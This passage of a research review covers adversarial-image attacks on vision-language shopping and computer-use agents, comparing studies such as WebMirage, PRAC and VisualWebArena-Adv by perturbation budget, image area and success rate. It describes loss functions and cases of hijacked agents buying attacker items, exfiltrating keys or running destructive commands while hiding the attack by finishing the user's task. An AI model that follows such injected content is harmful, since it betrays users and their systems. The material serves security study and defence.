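PRAC's lead over the output-text attack was largest, at 80.8% against 32.5%, when Qwen3-VL gave only an action and no reasoning. Both attacks used the written justification during the search, but the output-text attack was optimized to make the agent produce that text, which an agent that gives only an action never writes. Greater attention to the photo can affect the agent's choice whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

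### Whether attention does the work

Seip and Hein measured the attention directly. With clean photos, the target received 6.4% of the attention on the screenshot, close to its 6.7% share of the area. PRAC raised this to 21.2%, roughly three times the target's share of the area. This gave its listing a clear lead over the other four, but nearly four-fifths of the attention still went to the rest of the page.

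Attention also predicted choices when there was no attack. Seip and Hein ranked the five listings from most to least attention received by their photos, and recorded the rank of the one the model chose. The average rank ranged from 1.43 for Kimi-VL to 2.19 for EvoCUA. Choosing at random would give an average of 3, though the paper puts it at 2.5. Under PRAC, the average fell to between 1.03 and 1.30. Kimi-VL, whose choices without an attack followed attention most closely, was the most vulnerable model, and EvoCUA was the least. The other two models don't fit this pattern, because GLM-4.6V followed attention more closely than Qwen3-VL but was less vulnerable.

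In ablations on Qwen3-VL with 12 product photos, Seip and Hein removed one component of the attack at a time. The full attack succeeded in 98.6% of trials with the prompt they had used in the search and in 86.0% when the agent gave only actions. Targeting attention in a single layer near the end of the model lowered these rates to 97.2% and 70.2%, and including the attention heads that hardly draw on the image lowered them to 97.6% and 76.5%. Covering many layers and choosing the right heads thus mattered little with the search prompt, but quite a lot when the agent gave only actions.

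The largest loss came from leaving the agent's earlier steps out of the search, which reduced the rates to 80.7% and 60.0%. A perturbation computed on the shop page alone was less effective against a working agent, whose input also contains earlier screenshots and actions. Other content in the input therefore dilutes the perturbation's effect, but including that content in the search recovers most of the loss.

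Seip and Hein also tested Qwen3.5, in which only a quarter of the layers use standard attention. They could apply their objective only to those layers, but agents still chose the target in about 67% of trials, compared with about 24% with clean photos.

The evidence shows that searching for perturbations that increase attention is an effective way to find one that wins the sale, and that attention and choice rise together. It doesn't prove that the extra attention causes the choice. The same perturbation may also change what the photo's tokens represent, for instance by making the shirt resemble one the model tends to choose, and the model may attend to the photo more for that reason. One could separate the two explanations by running the model on the altered photo while holding its attention at the levels measured for the clean one. If the seller's advantage disappeared, attention would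 be the cause.

### One product has to win

Suppose an agent must choose one of five shirts on a page. If the model gives all five the same score and samples in proportion to the exponential of the score, each has a 20% chance. Raising the score of the seller's shirt by 1 increases its chance to about 40%, raising it by 2 to about 65%, and raising it by 3 to about 83%. If the agent always takes the option with the highest score, even a tiny lead wins every time.

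TokRA's results look different partly because a description can be half wrong. A model can report a cat on the dog's steps, which the strict test counts as a failure, but an agent that only slightly favours the seller's shirt still buys it. That choice is also hard to reverse, because the next screenshot shows the shirt in the cart and the agent continues from there.

One objection is that a small shift changes an agent's choice only when the options are nearly tied, and Seip and Hein's shop made near-ties likely. They left out prices so that agents wouldn't just take the cheapest item, and every product on the page satisfied the user's request. In their results, products that agents already chose fairly often with clean photos tended to reach higher success rates under attack, except on Kimi-VL, where nearly every photo succeeded.

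On the other hand, PRAC also overcame a preference that looked very firm. When Kimi-VL gave only actions and the photos were clean, it almost always took the first product on the page. With the altered photo, it chose the seller's product in 98.9% of trials, whichever of the five positions it was in. But a habit of taking the first acceptable item may be easier to override than a reason to reject the seller's shirt. If the user asked for the cheapest of the five and the seller's cost twice as much as the others, the altered photo would have to outweigh a price shown outside the seller's image. The shop experiment showed no prices, so it doesn't show how often the photo would succeed.

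## Experiments in which one altered image redirected an agent

An altered image can change what an agent's model writes without changing what the agent does, and the agent can take the attacker's intended action without producing the result the attacker wanted. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts successes at three levels. An attack succeeds at the *output* level if the model writes the attacker's target text, at the *action* level if the agent's parser turns that text into the intended action, and at the *consequence* level if the environment ends up in the intended state.

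When a seller alters a shirt's image to hijack a shopping agent, success can be measured by the model's output (a reply telling the software to click element 3), the agent's action (a click on the seller's listing), or the consequence (the seller's shirt in the cart). An attack can succeed at one level and fail at the next, since the parser may reject the format of the model's reply, or a banner may load and move the listing just before the click. Success rates therefore tend to fall from one level to the next, and a 90% rate for output may describe a weaker attack than a 30% rate for consequences.

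### The design of VisualWebArena-Adv

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, VisualWebArena-Adv, to measure the consequences of attacks. It uses an existing set of test websites for agents (a shop, a classifieds site and a forum). Each of its 200 tasks combines a request from an honest user with a goal for an attacker who controls one image or one piece of text on the site.

To create tasks, they ran the original benchmark's strongest agent on requests and kept those it completed. For each one, they picked an image the agent had seen along the way and wrote a goal for it using one of 26 templates. Sixteen templates plant a false fact, such as a wrong seller's name, mileage or number of reviews. The other ten change the agent's behaviour, such as by making it upvote a post or tell the user that an item is no longer available. When a false fact is planted, often the only consequence is that the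 user receives a false answer.

They selected the 200 requests with an agent that ran on GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Because a GPT-4V agent could handle all of these requests, the selection may slightly inflate GPT-4V's attack success rate compared with other models. Across the models and set-ups they tested, agents that completed more of the users' requests also tended to achieve more of the attacker's goals, since an agent that can't find the comment box, for example, can't post the attacker's comment.

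The attacker may change each colour value of one image by up to 16/256, and about 95% of the screenshot is unchanged. Wu and colleagues attacked agents running on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in versions available in the first half of 2024. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the attacks could succeed much more or less often on current agents.

### Where the 67% comes from

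The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 67%" in the same sentence as the imperceptible perturbation and the "less than 5%" of the page, but doesn't name the agent that reached it. In a passage on defences, Wu and colleagues compare GPT-4V at 67% with GPT-4o at 31%. Their main results identify 31% as GPT-4o's rate when an open captioner describes the altered image, so the 67% must be GPT-4V's rate with the same captioner.

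They tried four routes into an agent running on GPT-4o.

| Route | What the attacker changed | Captions with the attacker's content | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the page | Wording of a listing or post | no captions attacked | 40% |
| Open captioner | Pixels of one image | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes the captions | Pixels of one image | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot, no captions | Pixels of one image | no captions | 10% |

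For the second route, Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter an image so that LLaVA, the open model that captioned images for the agent, wrote the attacker's text as its caption. GPT-4o received the caption as ordinary text and reached the attacker's goal only about a third as often as the captions contained the attacker's text. The faint perturbation was still about three-quarters as effective as the attacker's text typed visibly on the page.

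For the last two routes, Wu and colleagues could not use gradients from GPT-4o, so they computed the perturbation on four open CLIP models. CLIP models turn images and text into comparable vectors, which can be used to calculate how well a description fits a picture. The researchers adjusted the pixels so that the picture fit a false description better and, where they supplied a true description, fit that one worse. In a separate test on GPT-4V, 71% of the altered pictures produced a caption equivalent to the false description. The share fell to 46% without the true description, and to between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model.

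This method also limits what the attacker can ask for. Wu and colleagues' examples of false descriptions are all short, such as a phone or a chair in a different colour, but their captioner attack made LLaVA write several sentences of instructions that no one would expect in a caption.

The attack succeeds 19% of the time when GPT-4o receives the picture separately to caption it. The rate falls to 10% in the fourth route, where GPT-4o receives the picture only as a small part of a screenshot, along with text that describes the real item. Wu and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that both the picture's relative size and the surrounding text affect the success rate.

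A 10% rate on 200 tasks means about 20 successes, and chance alone could move it by about four percentage points either way. Agents reaching the attacker's goals by accident probably doesn't explain the rate, though. In the experiments with added components described below, Wu and colleagues reported that this never happened on a first attempt with clean input.

### What "less than 5% of the pixels" establishes

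The figure establishes how little access the attacker needs. One ordinary product image is enough, and any seller can upload one.

The 67% and 31% success rates both come from the captioner route, in which the attacker's content reached the main model as text, so neither shows how often the altered image misled the main model's own vision. Only the 10% result tests what the abstract seems to describe, a faint change to a twentieth of the screenshot that redirects the model reading it.

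The 10% figure also doesn't show that a small area makes an attack weak, because Wu and colleagues both used a small picture and lacked access to GPT-4o's gradients. Seip and Hein's photo was about as small, but they could compute gradients through the models they attacked. Their photo secured the sale in most trials, though the task was arguably easier.

### Tracing an attack through the agent

To find out which part of an agent lets an attack through, Wu and colleagues draw the agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow *e* stands for the output that one component passes to the next. For a particular output *c*, such as one caption, they define its adversarial influence, AdvIn(*c*), as the highest success rate that any later components could produce after receiving *c*, provided the attacker doesn't interfere again. In their experiments, this is always 0 or 1. The weight of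 the arrow is the average over all the outputs that pass along it:

$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\big[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\big]$$

Suppose a captioner writes the attacker's instruction in 80% of runs and the main model follows it half the time. The arrow leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8, because a main model that always followed the instruction would reach the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The arrow leaving the main model has a weight of 0.4, because this model follows the instruction in only half of those runs. In the actual captioner attack on GPT-4o, the two weights were 0.92 and 0.31, so GPT-4o blocked about two-thirds of the attacks that the captioner let through.

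An arrow's weight depends only on what comes before the arrow, so researchers can measure the weight once and reuse it when they change a later component. The weight is an upper limit, however, so a weight of 0.92 on the captions doesn't predict what any particular model will do with them.

Wu and colleagues used the graph to study two kinds of agent that spend extra computing time checking their own work. In a reflexion agent, a second model, the evaluator, reviews the whole run. If it decides that the agent has not done what the user asked, it writes a critique and the agent tries once more. In a tree-search agent, the main model proposes up to three actions at each step, a model called the value function scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score.

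GPT-4o was the main model in both. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack by giving the attacker's caption to the targeted components and the correct caption to the others. Without any checking, the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks.

| Who received the attacker's caption | Agent with evaluator | Agent with value function |
|---|---|---|
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and checker | 36% | 38% |
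| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

A clean evaluator helped because it rejected some hijacked runs. First attempts reached the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and the evaluator approved these hijacked runs in 18% of all tasks. Second attempts added another 7%, for a total of 25%. When the evaluator also received the attacker's caption, it approved 21%, and second attempts added 15%, for a total of 36%. With the caption, the evaluator sometimes rejected a sound run and wrote a critique that pushed the agent towards the attacker's goal on the second attempt.

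Tree search failed in a similar way. The main model proposes several actions, including some it would not normally choose, and a misled value function may score one of those highest. This alone produced the 8% success rate in the last row, where the main model's own input was clean.

The differences are small. An increase from 31% to 36% is ten tasks out of 200, and an increase to 38% is fourteen. The abstract reports these as relative increases of 15% and 20%. Two quite different designs gave nearly the same results, which is somewhat reassuring.

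The second row is also the most realistic for an agent with a single captioner, because the software would normally pass the same caption to every component. To get the benefit in the first row, a developer would have to give the evaluator information that the attacker's image can't affect.

### Forcing an exact program from the screenshot

Aichberger and colleagues computed the perturbation directly on the model that reads the screen, without using a captioner. The model was Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. They used Windows Agent Arena, a test environment in which an agent controls a Windows computer by writing short Python programs that its software runs.

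Aichberger and colleagues set a much more specific target than a choice among five shirts. The model had to write a fixed program of 33 or 52 tokens exactly. One program starts an endless process that fills the computer with junk data, and the other opens a pornographic website. They specified the whole program because they found that agents pushed only towards a harmful aim often could not work out the steps themselves.

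The budget was larger than the seller's. The amplitude bound was 25/255, and the patch covered about 14% of the screenshot when placed in the middle of a desktop background, or 12% when it appeared as a picture in a social media post. The perturbation also had to work despite the roughly 3,900 to 6,200 text tokens of instructions and screen descriptions that the model received with every screenshot.

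They first computed each patch for one user request on one screen, then computed patches for all 144 combinations of 12 requests and 12 screens. The table gives the range across four patches, one for each program in each setting. At temperature 0, the model always writes its most likely next token, while at temperature 1 it samples from the full range of its predictions.

| Patch computed on | Patch tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
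|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, new screens, different screen parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

In the second row, a patch that had worked every time on the screen it was trained on failed when a few desktop icons were rearranged or different posts appeared further down the feed. Training the patch on a dozen varied screens fixed this completely at temperature 0. But the "new screens" differed only in what surrounded the patch, which stayed in the same place, so these results don't show that it would work elsewhere on the screen.

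The rates are lower at temperature 1 partly because the model must sample every token of a long program correctly. The search stopped once each token had a probability of at least 99%. If every probability were exactly 99%, the model would produce a complete 52-token program only 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of the time. Aichberger and colleagues measured about 90% for that program on new desktop screens, which implies an average probability of roughly 99.8% per token.

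They also tested patches that an agent reaches in the middle of a task. The agent started at an empty desktop and took up to ten steps to open a browser and reach the social media site. They then inserted the altered post into its screenshot. On feeds they had not used in the search, the two patches succeeded in 67% and 42% of runs at temperature 0, compared with 100% when the agent started on the site. The record of earlier steps in the model's input probably accounts for much of the drop. Seip and Hein had a similar result when they left the agent's earlier steps out of their search.

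Aichberger and colleagues counted exact copies of the program text, so all these rates measure the model's output. The agent's software runs whatever program the model writes, so the action follows almost automatically, but it may not have the intended effect. The program that opens the website clicks a fixed spot near the top of the screen, where the browser's address bar should be, and would fail if the window opened elsewhere. The attack also depends heavily on the model. A patch that worked on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision never succeeded on a fourth.

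### Changing the whole page

Aichberger and colleagues computed their changes on the screenshot itself. A web attacker has to change the page instead, and the screenshot may not reproduce the page's colours exactly, because a computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor and a screenshot can contain the adjusted values. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) focuses on this conversion from page to screenshot. An earlier version, *EnvInjection*, reports a test that added perturbations computed on screenshots to the page's pixels and had a success rate of zero on all five open models tested.

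Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate each monitor's colour adjustment, so that they could compute gradients through it, a differentiable version of the resizing step, and the VLM. They tested the attack on 212 copies of real webpages and 500 pages that GPT-4 Turbo had written. With an amplitude bound of 16/255, success rates ranged from 96.3% to 97.5% across the five models.

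Wang and colleagues assume a far more powerful attacker than the shirt seller. This attacker, either the site's operator or an intruder, can edit the page's source code. They add a script that redraws the page with the perturbation and keeps the original buttons working in an invisible layer on top. The perturbation can cover up to 100% of the visible page. The attacker could also rewrite the page directly, but visitors might notice. Visible pop-ups with written instructions did much worse in the same tests, succeeding between 2.5% and 34.5% of the time.

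A trial counted as a success if the model wrote exactly the action the attacker had chosen, usually a click at a random point on the screen. Wang and colleagues did not carry out the click. They also drew the agent's previous actions at random, so they never tested the perturbation with the history of a real task.

The zero success rate for ordinary screenshot attacks matters to the seller, whose photo also has to pass through a stranger's display settings. How much the colours change depends on the monitor and on how the agent's software captures the screen. Other experiments have succeeded with pictures on live pages, so such attacks can work in a browser.

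### From output to consequence in 600 live runs

Like Aichberger and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tried to make an agent run a harmful command, but they put the altered image on a working webpage and then checked what happened to the computer.

The researchers chose 15 harmful goals, five each for stealing data, tampering with files, and deleting or disabling something. Examples include copying a private key into the attacker's folder and stopping a network service. They combined each goal with two websites they controlled and four harmless user requests, and ran all 120 combinations once on each of five open models. The tests used virtual machines with no real data.

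Their three measures match the three levels. T-ASR is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the full target command. TAPR is the share in which the parser's result fits the intended action of opening a terminal and entering the command. E2E-ASR is the share in which the computer ends up in the attacker's chosen state, for example with the stolen file in place.

| Model | Output (T-ASR) | Action (TAPR) | Consequence (E2E-ASR) |
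|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

There were 507 target outputs, 282 intended actions and 122 harmful consequences. More than half of the harmful consequences came from Qwen3.5-4B. Without that model, their rate was 55 out of 480, or about 11%.

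UI-TARS produced the target command in every case, which would make it the most vulnerable of the five models if output were the only measure, but it never caused any harm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to clumsy operation, such as clicking in the wrong place or repeating the same action. A developer who made the model better at ordinary tasks could therefore also remove this obstacle to attacks. EvoCUA was safer because it tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting. Skill doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the larger of the two Qwen models was much harder to hijack than the smaller one.

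Part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% may come from moving to a live page rather than from the parser. Liu and colleagues describe T-ASR as an offline measure in one passage but report it with the online results in another. They also mention cases that produced the command in offline tests but failed on the live page, where rendering, cropping and compression alter the picture. If they measured the 84.5% rate on stored screenshots, the drop includes both the loss from moving to a live page and the loss from turning the text into an action.

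The harmless requests also made the attack easier, because all four already required the agent to open a terminal and write something. A shopping agent has no reason to open a terminal, and its software may not allow it.

In some of the successful attacks, the agent carried out the attacker's command first and then returned to the user's request. The user would have received the expected result and seen no sign of the attack. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent finished the user's task would have recorded these runs as normal.

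The budget was the largest of any local attack in this section. The amplitude bound was about 32/255, twice the usual ceiling for perturbations that researchers call imperceptible. The picture measured 700 × 500 pixels, which would cover about a third of the 1280 × 800 example page, or 17% of a 1920 × 1080 screen.

The picture also stopped working when it was moved. In a control test, it produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position. Liu and colleagues then moved it to eight positions around that point, and it failed in all 96 trials. This isn't surprising, since they had computed the picture for one fixed position, but it would make the picture useless to a seller who can't control the order of the listings. Seip and Hein avoided the problem by averaging over all five positions during the search.

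### Overriding a price

Seip and Hein's shop had no prices, which left open whether a faint perturbation could make an agent buy a shirt that costs more than the others. Qian and Kang (2026) tested this in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* with 200 simulated shopping screens that they modelled on Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each screen had a cheap item at $10 to $50 and an expensive one at $200 to $2,000. The user asked for the cheapest item, and the attacker could alter only the picture of the expensive one, by up to 8/255.

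With clean pictures, the two agents chose the expensive item in 4% of cases, so they could evidently read and compare prices. With the altered picture, the first agent chose it in 82% of cases and the second in 79%. The first agent chose it in 7% of cases with random noise of the same strength, and in 32% with a visible "Best Deal" label.

The search had two aims. One was to make the model write the screen coordinates of the expensive item. The other was to change how the vision encoder represents the picture, by moving it closer to the average of 500 cheap household and office items and away from the original. In simplified form, for a single model, the attacker minimises

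$$L = L_{\text{click}} + \lambda\,\big[\,1 - \cos(e', \bar e_{\text{cheap}}) + \beta \cos(e', e)\,\big]$$

where *e* is the encoding of the original picture, *e'* that of the altered one, and ē the average for the cheap items. The weights λ and β were 1.5 and 0.5. Aiming only for the coordinates succeeded in 45% of cases and changing only the encoding in 39%, compared with 82% for both together.

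Qian and Kang describe this as a visual impression overriding the written price. The choices fit that description, but the evidence for what happens inside the model is weaker. In 45% of successful attacks, the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the high price and still described the item as good value. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached the other item's price to the expensive one. In the last group, the agent misread the page rather than overriding a price it had read correctly. The model's attention to the price text also fell from 28% to 11% of the total, but, as with Seip and Hein's attention measurements, this doesn't establish the cause.

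The wording of the request seems to matter too. In a supplementary test, the attack succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user set a firm limit of $50, and in about 95% when the user asked vaguely for the best deal. Qian and Kang warn against comparing these figures directly with their main results.

The result is encouraging for the shirt seller, but it comes from an easier setting. Each screen had two products instead of five, and the attacker knew where the target would appear. The attack succeeded at the level of action if the agent selected the expensive item on a simulated screen, and no purchase followed. The agents ran on Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-1.6, both more than two years old when the paper appeared. The attack succeeded between 35% and 41% of the time on three closed models, which had to give a click position in a single reply.

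A preliminary test suggests that also giving the agent a text outline of the page would reduce the attack's success. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases when the agent had only the screenshot and in 52% when it also had the outline. With the outline alone, the rate was 13%, even though the altered pixels should not have reached the model. Qian and Kang caution against attributing that 13% to the image. It is well above the 4% they measured with clean images, so differences of several percentage points in this test may have causes other than the perturbation.

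## How strength and size affect success, and how to compare studies

The maximum change to each colour value (the amplitude bound) ranged from 8 to 32 steps across these experiments, and the altered area ranged from about a twentieth of the screen to all of it. The experiments also used different models, goals and tests of success, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of strength or size. The best evidence on both comes from Han and colleagues, who varied the amplitude bound and the size of the picture one at a time in tests of their attack, WebMirage.

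### How WebMirage prepares a picture

The seller has to prepare one photo for a page that changes on every visit, so WebMirage recomposes the page during the search. Han and colleagues first mark the positions that serve the same purpose and are about the same size, such as the tiles of a product grid. At each step, their software places the altered photo in a random tile and fills the other tiles with pictures of similar products. It then rebuilds the numbered list of elements and uses the new number of the seller's item as the target.

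The search also ignores most of what the model writes, because the agent's parser discards it. To find the few tokens that matter, Han and colleagues analysed each agent's code without running it. They followed the model's reply through every operation that trims or searches the text, up to the point where the browser receives a command. The search then raises the probability of the surviving tokens alone. In simplified notation, it solves

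$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[-\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{j \in A_k}\log P\big(y_k^{\,j}\;\big|\;y_k^{<j},\, I(x+\delta,k,z),\, q_k\big)\right]$$

where *k* is the tile that holds the photo, *z* the set of competing pictures, *I* the resulting screenshot and *q*ₖ the text input, including the numbered list. The target reply is *y*ₖ, and *A*ₖ contains the positions of the tokens that the parser keeps.

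Training the pictures only on the action tokens, rather than on the full reply, raised their success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The search also converged after 441 rounds on average, whereas the full-reply version had not converged after 1,500.

### Results on 2,250 tasks

The tests covered 1,710 tasks on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 tasks in VisualWebArena's test shop. Two existing agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, worked on the public sites, each with five open VLMs. In the test shop, an agent running on CogVLM received the screenshot with either an accessibility tree or numbered boxes. On the public sites, Han and colleagues replaced an existing picture with an altered one only in their own browser, so no customers saw it.

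At 16/255, SeeAct clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of trials, WebVoyager in 85.4%, and the two test-shop agents in 96.2% and 95.8%. The published figure of 91.9% is the plain average of these four rates. When the altered picture was visible but irrelevant to the request, the agents selected it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time.

All these rates come from page layouts that the search had already used. On new layouts, SeeAct's rates fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites and by 5 to 8 points on the home-services site. Weighted by the number of tasks, SeeAct's average rate fell from 90.0% to about 86%. A harder test used 420 retail tasks with exactly four suitable items on the page. The success rate fell from 97.4% with one unfamiliar competitor to 91.4% with three, and from 96.8% in the original position to 85.6% after three changes of position. When both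 the competitors and the position changed, the rate fell to 80.0%.

Most of the clicks led to the outcome the attacker wanted. When SeeAct worked through whole tasks, from the user's request to a purchase, booking or choice of provider, it chose the attacker's item in 86.9% of runs. Another 265 runs failed after the click. About nine in ten of those stopped at a loading error, pop-up or login page, and in the rest the agent moved away from the item.

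The choice of agents limits how far these results apply to current products. The models are older and open, such as LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3-Vision and Qwen2-VL, which is two versions behind Qwen3-VL. All the agents choose from a list of labelled elements. Han and colleagues exclude agents that give pixel coordinates, which Anthropic's computer use tool requires.

### Strength and size, varied separately

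The strength test used SeeAct's retail tasks. For the size test, Han and colleagues built pages with four pictures of equal size and resized all four together. The table gives averages over the five public-site models.

| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude bound (ε) | 8/255: 73.2% | 16/255: 93.8% | 32/255: 98.9% |
| Area share of the altered picture | 2%: 62.8% | 5%: 85.3% | 10%: 97.4% |

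The attack's failure rate fell steeply as the pixel budget grew, from 26.8% to 6.2% to 1.1%. Han and colleagues take the small gain in success above 16/255 as a sign that the attack is levelling off, but success can't exceed 100%, which limits the possible gain.

The success rate also fell as the picture's area shrank, but far less than proportionally. It was 97.4% at an area share of 10%, 85.3% at 5%, and 62.8% at 2%. A proportional decline would have given about 49% at 5% and 19% at 2%.

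Two features of the size test make the attack easier than it would be in a real shop. Han and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each size, so the results apply to a seller who knows how large the photo will appear. The competing pictures shrank along with the attacker's, which always made up a quarter of the total picture area. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when a seller's photo is smaller than the competing ones.

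WebMirage averaged 74.0% on the home-services site, which had small thumbnails, compared with 93.8% on retail sites. The small thumbnails probably contributed to the lower average, but users of that site also tend to ask for attributes such as experience, which a photo doesn't show. Han and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

In a linear model, doubling the area should help an attack about as much as doubling ε. The results roughly match this prediction. Two successive doublings of ε multiplied the odds of success (successes per failure) by 5.5 and then 5.9, and doubling the area share from 5% to 10% multiplied them by 6.5. However, the two tests used different pages, and neither combined a large picture with a small ε.

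Wu and colleagues found that size had a weaker effect on success in an artificial test of their black-box attack. They placed four pictures on a blank background, one altered to fit a false description, and asked the model which picture matched it. They varied the resolution of the pictures and of the screenshot, and whether the model also received text about the real items. The area shares below assume that the pictures and the screenshot are square.

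| Picture and screenshot width (pixels) | Area share | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 in 2048 | 0.4% | 29% | 13% |
| 256 in 2048 | 1.6% | 40% | 33% |
| 128 in 512 | 6.3% | 45% | 22% |
| 256 in 512 | 25% | 55% | 38% |

From the first row to the last, the area share grows 64-fold, while success without text less than doubles. Text about the real items lowered success in every row, by 7 to 23 percentage points. With text present, the attack succeeded more often with the 256-pixel picture on the large screenshot than with the 128-pixel picture on the small one, although the larger picture's area share was a quarter as large. This suggests that the picture's pixel count may matter as well as its share of the screen. The lowest figures are hard to interpret, because a model guessing among four pictures would be right 25% of the time and Wu and colleagues give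 no rate for unaltered pictures. The researchers suggest that agents on phones may be more vulnerable, since a picture there fills more of the screen.

Success falls much more when perturbations are very faint. Seip and Hein halved ε from 8/255 to 4/255 in tests with 12 product photos and Qwen3-VL. Success fell from 98.6% to 60.3% with the prompt used in the search, and from 86.0% to 36.3% when the agent gave only an action. Agents choose an unaltered photo about 20% of the time, so the second drop removed roughly three-quarters of the effect. Seip and Hein kept the search settings chosen for 8/255, so settings tuned for 4/255 might recover some of the loss.

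Limiting an attacker to a small area of the page makes the attack harder but does not protect the agent. With white-box access to an older open model, a seller who controls 5% of the page has a good chance of succeeding with a pixel budget of 16/255, and often with 8/255. At 4/255, the outcome depends heavily on how the agent answers.

### The agent studies side by side

The table below lists the main results on agents. "About 0" in the clean column means an agent would hardly ever write the attacker's exact program, command or coordinates by accident.

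| Study | ε | Area share | Access | Control of position | Test of success | Clean baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, captioner | 16/256 | under 5% of the page, all of the captioner's input | white-box captioner, black-box main model | set by the test page | final state of the site, or the answer | about 0 | 31% (GPT-4o), 67% (GPT-4V) |
| Wu and colleagues, screenshot only | 16/256 | under 5% | black-box | set by the test page | same | about 0 | 10% (GPT-4o) |
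| Aichberger and colleagues | 25/255 | 12–14% | white-box | full | exact program in the output | about 0 | 100% on new requests and screens at temperature 0, 75–90% at temperature 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | up to 100% | white-box | full | exact action in the output | about 0 | 96.3–97.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | about 32/255 | 700 × 500 pixels | white-box | full | final state of the computer | about 0 | 20.3% |
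| Qian and Kang | 8/255 | one of two product pictures | white-box | known in advance | item selected on a simulated screen | 4% | 82% and 79% |
| Seip and Hein, shop | 8/255 | 6.7% | white-box | none | product named or clicked | 20.7% | 83.7% |
| Seip and Hein, booking site | 8/255 | 4.9% | white-box | none | same | 11.2% | 50.5% |
| Han and colleagues | 16/255 | varies by task | white-box | none | browser executes the click | 0, through choice of tasks | 91.9% |

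Seip and Hein's attack succeeded 83.7% of the time at ε = 8/255, while Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded 20.3% of the time at 32/255, despite the stronger perturbation. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since Liu and colleagues required actual harm to a computer, while Seip and Hein required a choice among five acceptable products. Access to the model also matters a great deal. The 10% and 83.7% results come from images of similar size, but only Seip and Hein could compute gradients through the models they attacked.

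Even the two most similar studies are hard to rank. Seip and Hein's attack succeeded in about 79% of the trials the seller would otherwise have lost, compared with 91.9% for WebMirage, but WebMirage's amplitude bound was twice as large. At the same bound of 8/255, WebMirage's rate on retail tasks was 73.2%, about six points below Seip and Hein's. That gap could easily come from the models, since the two studies have none in common.

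### Why re-tests disagree

Both studies also ran earlier attacks for comparison, and their figures for the same two attacks look quite different.

| Attack | Tested by Han and colleagues | Tested by Seip and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 0%, through choice of tasks | 20.7% |
| From VisualWebArena-Adv | 8.9–15.6% | 19.7% |
| Chameleon | 16.6–18.4% | 31.1% |
| The study's own | 85.4–96.2% | 83.7% |

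Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Chameleon in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. They pointed out that in two consecutive searches for "Apple" on the shopping site JD.com, the same picture appeared in different places with different products, banners and text around it. When they tested earlier attacks under such conditions, including those of Wu and colleagues and Aichberger and colleagues, success rates were close to zero. Both later studies set out to solve this problem.

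Their own method has a language model generate many realistic versions of the target website, with the altered picture in different places, and trains the picture on screenshots of them. The loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(a, \hat a) + \lambda\, L_{\text{attn}}$$

The first term pushes the agent's output *a* towards a fixed action *â*, such as opening a web address chosen by the attacker. The second shifts the model's attention from the rest of the screen to the picture. In Seip and Hein's version, this term is the average attention outside the picture divided by the average attention inside it.

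Much of the apparent conflict over Chameleon comes from the clean baseline, which is zero in Han and colleagues' tests and 20.7% in Seip and Hein's. If all of those 20.7% of trials still counted as successes under Chameleon, the attack added 10.4 of the remaining 79.3 percentage points, or about 13%. That is close to the 17.4% average that Han and colleagues measured.

Both studies found their versions of Chameleon weak, but both versions differ from the original in ways that could explain the result. The original goal was to open a fixed address, which requires the same command on every page. Han and colleagues instead used a command to click a fixed element number, taken from one reference page. When the shop reorders its products, that command clicks someone else's item. If the target item is equally likely to carry any of four numbers, an image that always produced the command would succeed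 only a quarter of the time.

Han and colleagues also point out that Chameleon trains on the whole reply, including words the parser discards. But WebMirage reached 70.4% when it trained on the whole reply with the correct number for each page, so the fixed number and Chameleon's other features would have to explain most of the gap to 17.4%.

Seip and Hein made different changes to Chameleon. They lowered ε from 32/255 to 8/255, targeted the written justification instead of an action, and replaced the generated websites with random reshuffling of their own shop. They gave the ordinary output-text attack the same improvements as their own attack, including the slow rotation of competitors, but kept Chameleon's faster reshuffling. This is faithful to Chameleon's idea of constant variation, but it means that only one of the two rivals, the output-text attack, benefited from their tuning.

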